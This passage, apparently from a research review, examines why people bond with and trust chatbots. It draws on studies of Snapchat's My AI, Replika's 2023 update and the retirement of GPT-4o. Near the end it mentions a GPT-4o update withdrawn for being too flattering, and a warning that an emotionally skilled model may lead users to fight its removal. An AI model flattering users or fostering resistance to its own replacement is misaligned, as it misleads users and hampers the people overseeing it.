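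Schimmelpfennig and colleagues point out that humanlike design did not make the chatbot seem more competent or more likely to share the user's goals. Another explanation, from the incentives view, is that participants knew the AI would gain by keeping everything, and a friendly conversation about food does not change that incentive.

The experiment is good evidence that warmth does not automatically produce trust, at least in a brief chat about everyday subjects. It provides little evidence about steadiness, because nobody had seen the AI play before. In a better test, people would play many rounds with either a warm but erratic AI or a cold but consistent one, then say whether they would miss it. The researchers did this work at Google, which has a commercial interest in humanlike chatbots.

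### Four weeks with My AI

Bonds usually take longer than one conversation to form. In 2024, for *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026), Landerberg, Flatmo and Said asked 27 Swedes and Norwegians aged 18 to 30 to use My AI, the chatbot in the messaging app Snapchat, however they liked for four weeks. Participants answered open questions after one, two and four weeks.

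Useful answers raised participants' trust in the chatbot, mostly when little was at stake. One participant reported making an excellent carbonara from its instructions. Quick replies and a friendly tone made it easy to talk to. But many would not rely on it for facts because it gave no sources, and nearly all were unsure what Snapchat did with their conversations. Advertisements reminded one participant that the company wanted to make money. Too much friendliness also lowered trust, and one participant called the chatbot "a system to stroke one's ego".

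By the end of the study, some participants found it more natural to talk to My AI, while others had become more critical. None described a strong bond, so a friendly manner and a month of experience were not enough to create one. However, the participants had not been looking for a companion, and the researchers had recruited them through their own contacts.

People who choose a companion app may respond differently. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes a 12-week study of 25 users of Replika, an app that provides an AI friend or partner. Their relationships with the chatbot generally formed gradually, as the steadiness explanation predicts, but varied widely in how far they developed.

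### Why people confide in chatbots

Some people tell their secrets to machines they haven't known for long. Jiang (2024), in *Self-Disclosure to AI*, discusses BlabDroid, a project in which Alexander Reben sent out small, simple robots to ask people personal questions. People often gave the robots more intimate answers than they would have given a human. Jiang suggests that people confide in machines because the machines seem neutral, consistent and unlikely to judge.

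This supports a modest version of the predictability view. Someone who confides in a chatbot can predict that it won't laugh at them or tell their mother. They can infer this from what kind of thing they think a chatbot is, without a record of its past behavior.

It is less clear that such a person trusts the chatbot, since they may see no risk in confiding in it. Jiang points out that there is a risk, but it comes from the company, which may store the conversation, analyse it or use it for training. Jiang's paper is theoretical and does not measure which of these reasons matters most.

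### When Replika changed

When a company alters a chatbot people already love, the change is a natural experiment. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) studied one such change in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. They propose that a companion's consistent persona makes users feel they know who it is and how it will react, which enables trust and allows a bond to form. This is very close to the view that bonds depend on predictability.

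In a survey of 101 users from Replika groups on Reddit, people felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though less close than to a close family member. Another 120 users imagined losing various things forever and rated how much they would mourn each one on a 100-point scale. They gave their Replika 64, compared with 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They expected to be about as disappointed by losing their favourite app as by losing their Replika, but to mourn the Replika more. Both samples came from Replika's online communities, so casual users may be much less attached.

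In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. In response, the company removed erotic role play for everyone. Companions that used to flirt now said "let's change the subject". De Freitas and colleagues used software to classify the tone of 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February.

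| Posts per day | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 24 | 60 |
| Negative | 23 | 141 |

Among posts with a clear tone, the negative share rose from 49% to 70%. Nothing similar happened in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update. In March the company let users who had signed up before February restore their old companions.

This shows that the change upset people, but not that unpredictability did, since a companion that always changes the subject is easier to predict than one that flirts. The users' prediction of how the companion would treat them turned out to be wrong, which fits the version of the predictability view that concerns aims.

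The results fit the warmth explanation equally well, because the companion had become colder. Users had also lost a feature they were paying for, but some free users seem to have found their companions' personalities changed too, so that loss is probably not the whole explanation. To separate the effects of steadiness and warmth, a company would have to change a companion while keeping it equally affectionate.

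### What users lost with GPT-4o

The replacement of GPT-4o comes a little closer to such a test, because OpenAI did not design the new model, GPT-5, to reject anyone. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and replaced it on 7 August 2025. After protests under the hashtag #keep4o, it brought GPT-4o back within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

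Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% expressed practical dependence on it, and 6% expressed both. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another said that using a new model was like meeting a new person. A creative professional described losing a business partner without notice.

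If the developer replaced the model behind her agent, Ines would suffer the practical kind of loss. She might have to relearn how to word her instructions and which jobs to check, but she would not grieve.

Wu collected a larger set of 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to sort them. About 23,000 included a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each of these could count towards two categories.

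| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and relational continuity | 37% |
| Interaction style and response quality | 31% |
| Users' rights | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25% |
| Personalised support and shared history | 11% |

The most common reason includes emotional support and a sense of safety as well as steadiness, so a post saying that GPT-4o was comforting would count alongside one saying that it was always the same. The next most common reason, interaction style, includes empathy and is closer to warmth. Among posts that mentioned personalised support or shared history, 63% also mentioned trust and relational continuity, as one would expect if bonds grow out of a long record of interaction.

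Both studies cover only people who used a protest hashtag, and Wu's posts came from just 6,270 accounts. The studies show what some users felt, but not how common the feeling was. Wu also hasn't finished checking how the posts were sorted.

Many users thought the newer models were colder. A Japanese comment in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described the old model as warmer, "like a friend of my heart". Others called its successors "robotic" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested these complaints and concluded that the models' empathy had not changed. If that is right, people mourned a model whose replacement was no less empathetic, which suggests that unfamiliarity can damage a bond by itself. But a clinical measure of empathy might miss what users meant by warmth, such as a playful way of writing.

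Users mostly blamed OpenAI for their loss. One told its chief executive that the decision was a good way to lose users' trust forever. Lai found that posts describing the change as forced or imposed were much more likely than others to discuss rights and consent (52% compared with 15%), though only 31 posts used such language. They were no more likely to express grief. This fits the commitment view, according to which people can feel betrayed by a company that owed them something, even when it is the product they are attached to.

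### Behaving the same and being the same

If a bond depended only on predictability, a perfect copy of a companion would do just as well as the original. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, proposes an experiment that could test this. Researchers would keep everything users can perceive about a robot the same, but tell some users it was their old robot, repaired, and others it was a new copy. Both groups could predict the robot's behaviour equally well. If the second group cared less about the robot, the bond would depend on something besides predictability.

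Ru suggests that people recognise a particular AI by its appearance and voice, what it is usually like, and the history they share with it. These may not matter equally, so an update that changes one important habit might seem to replace the companion, while a much larger update might upset no one. The theory draws heavily on research about people, and nobody has tested it as a whole on AI.

According to Lai, a study by Jaime Banks found that when the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to recreate their companion on another service. Others thought of the companion as inseparable from the app and grieved as if it had died. So for some people the same personality is enough, while others need the same individual.

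### Chatbots as fictional characters

People also form bonds with characters who do not exist. In "Talkative AI and the fiction of artificial minds" (2026), Tom Roberts, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, uses this to explain relationships with chatbots. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI Make-Believe Allows Deep Emotional Bonds Without Moral Guilt*, he doubts that fluent text is evidence of a mind, because feelings and perceptions seem to depend on having a living body, which a chatbot lacks. He also argues that users need not believe in such a mind, because they often just imagine one, as readers do with a character in a novel.

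Unlike the reader of a novel, the user of a chatbot helps to create the fiction, appears in it and can talk to the character about real events. In an earlier paper, *Real Feeling and Fictional Time in Human-AI Interactions*, Krueger and Roberts (2024) also consider what people imagine an AI is doing when they are not looking at it.

Roberts thinks this explains why people can feel affection for a chatbot but have few qualms about wiping its memory or switching it off. The University of Exeter's *“Fictional” chatbots help explain popularity of artificial intelligence* quotes him saying that users "make-believe that they are trusted, likeable companions" while knowing that little is morally at stake.

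The protests over Replika and GPT-4o are difficult for this account to explain, since many users had very strong qualms. Roberts could answer that people also cry when a favourite character dies, and that they can mourn their own loss without believing that anyone else was harmed. However, Replika users expected to mourn their companions more than they would a favourite game character, and some GPT-4o users wrote about the model as if OpenAI were killing someone. Make-believe probably describes casual users better than the most attached ones.

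If Roberts is right about even some users, those users can bond with an AI without trusting it in the ordinary sense. A reader can love a charming liar in a novel without expecting the truth from him. Similarly, a user can enjoy pretending to trust a chatbot and still refuse to act on anything it says.

Predictability may matter even in make-believe, because characters have to behave consistently. A Replika that suddenly rejects its human partner spoils the story, as the kindest character in a novel would by turning cruel for no reason. The bond could then depend on the chatbot's steady personality but not on the reliability of its information.

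Roberts warns that a friendly and convincing character may be unreliable. A chatbot discusses news, politics and medicine as well as its imaginary feelings, and users who grow fond of it may also trust it on factual subjects. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. A chatbot that praises every business plan is warm and predictable, but its praise doesn't help users tell good plans from bad ones.

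*Trusting Conversational Artificial Intelligence in Mental Healthcare Provision* (2026) cites Mark Coeckelbergh's idea that we trust those who appear trustworthy and play the social game well. On this view, which separates trust even further from reliability, a user's trust in a charming chatbot is real but justified only if the chatbot deserves it.

*Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* (2025) argues that comparing relationships with chatbots to fiction is useful but leaves the ethical worries unresolved. In *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, Voinea, Register and colleagues compare chatbots with novels and video games to decide who is responsible when a user is harmed. One difference they examine is how much control the creators have. A novelist chooses every line before anyone reads it, but a developer does not know what a chatbot will say to a particular user.

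### The benefits and harms of attachment

De Freitas and colleagues cite several studies in which Replika users reported feeling better and less lonely, and one experiment in which AI companions reduced loneliness. In Lai's sample, some people credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety or depression. Reports like these come from people who kept using the product, so they probably overstate the average benefit.

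The same problem affects evidence of harm. Emotionally dependent users may have poor mental health because of their companion, or they may have sought a companion because they were already struggling. The Replika update provides better evidence of cause and effect, because a regulator's order prompted the change and users' posts became more negative straight afterwards. But it shows the harm of disrupting a bond, not that people would have been better off without one.

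Companies could reduce that harm. Lai suggests archives, optional access to old models and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model. Ru would let users choose which memories and traits to keep, since keeping everything would mean storing a lot of private information.

Attachment can also make it harder to withdraw a model, even when there is good reason to. OpenAI counted a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model good at responding to emotions can lead users to oppose its removal. If such a model turned out to be unsafe, the people most exposed to it might campaign to keep it.

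### Whether attachment helps people predict a chatbot

Attached users spend far more time with a chatbot than casual users do, so they should be better at predicting its tone and habits. But attachment may also make people more forgiving of mistakes, which gives them less reason to remember them. In the My AI study, participants who treated the chatbot as a social partner tolerated imprecise answers better than those who used it to look things up.

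None of these studies asked attached users to predict what a chatbot would do. The closest evidence is the experiment by Schuff and colleagues with restaurant reviews. After the researchers accounted for other factors, people who trusted a program more were worse at predicting it. Those participants had no bond with the program, so the result may not apply to attached users.

Researchers could adapt that experiment by showing new and long-standing users the start of a conversation and asking them to predict the tone of the reply and whether its facts would be right. Long-standing users might well be better than new users at predicting tone but worse at predicting accuracy. Someone who had talked to GPT-4o every day for a year might have known exactly how it would console them, but neither skill would have helped them predict that OpenAI would remove it from ChatGPT in August 2025.
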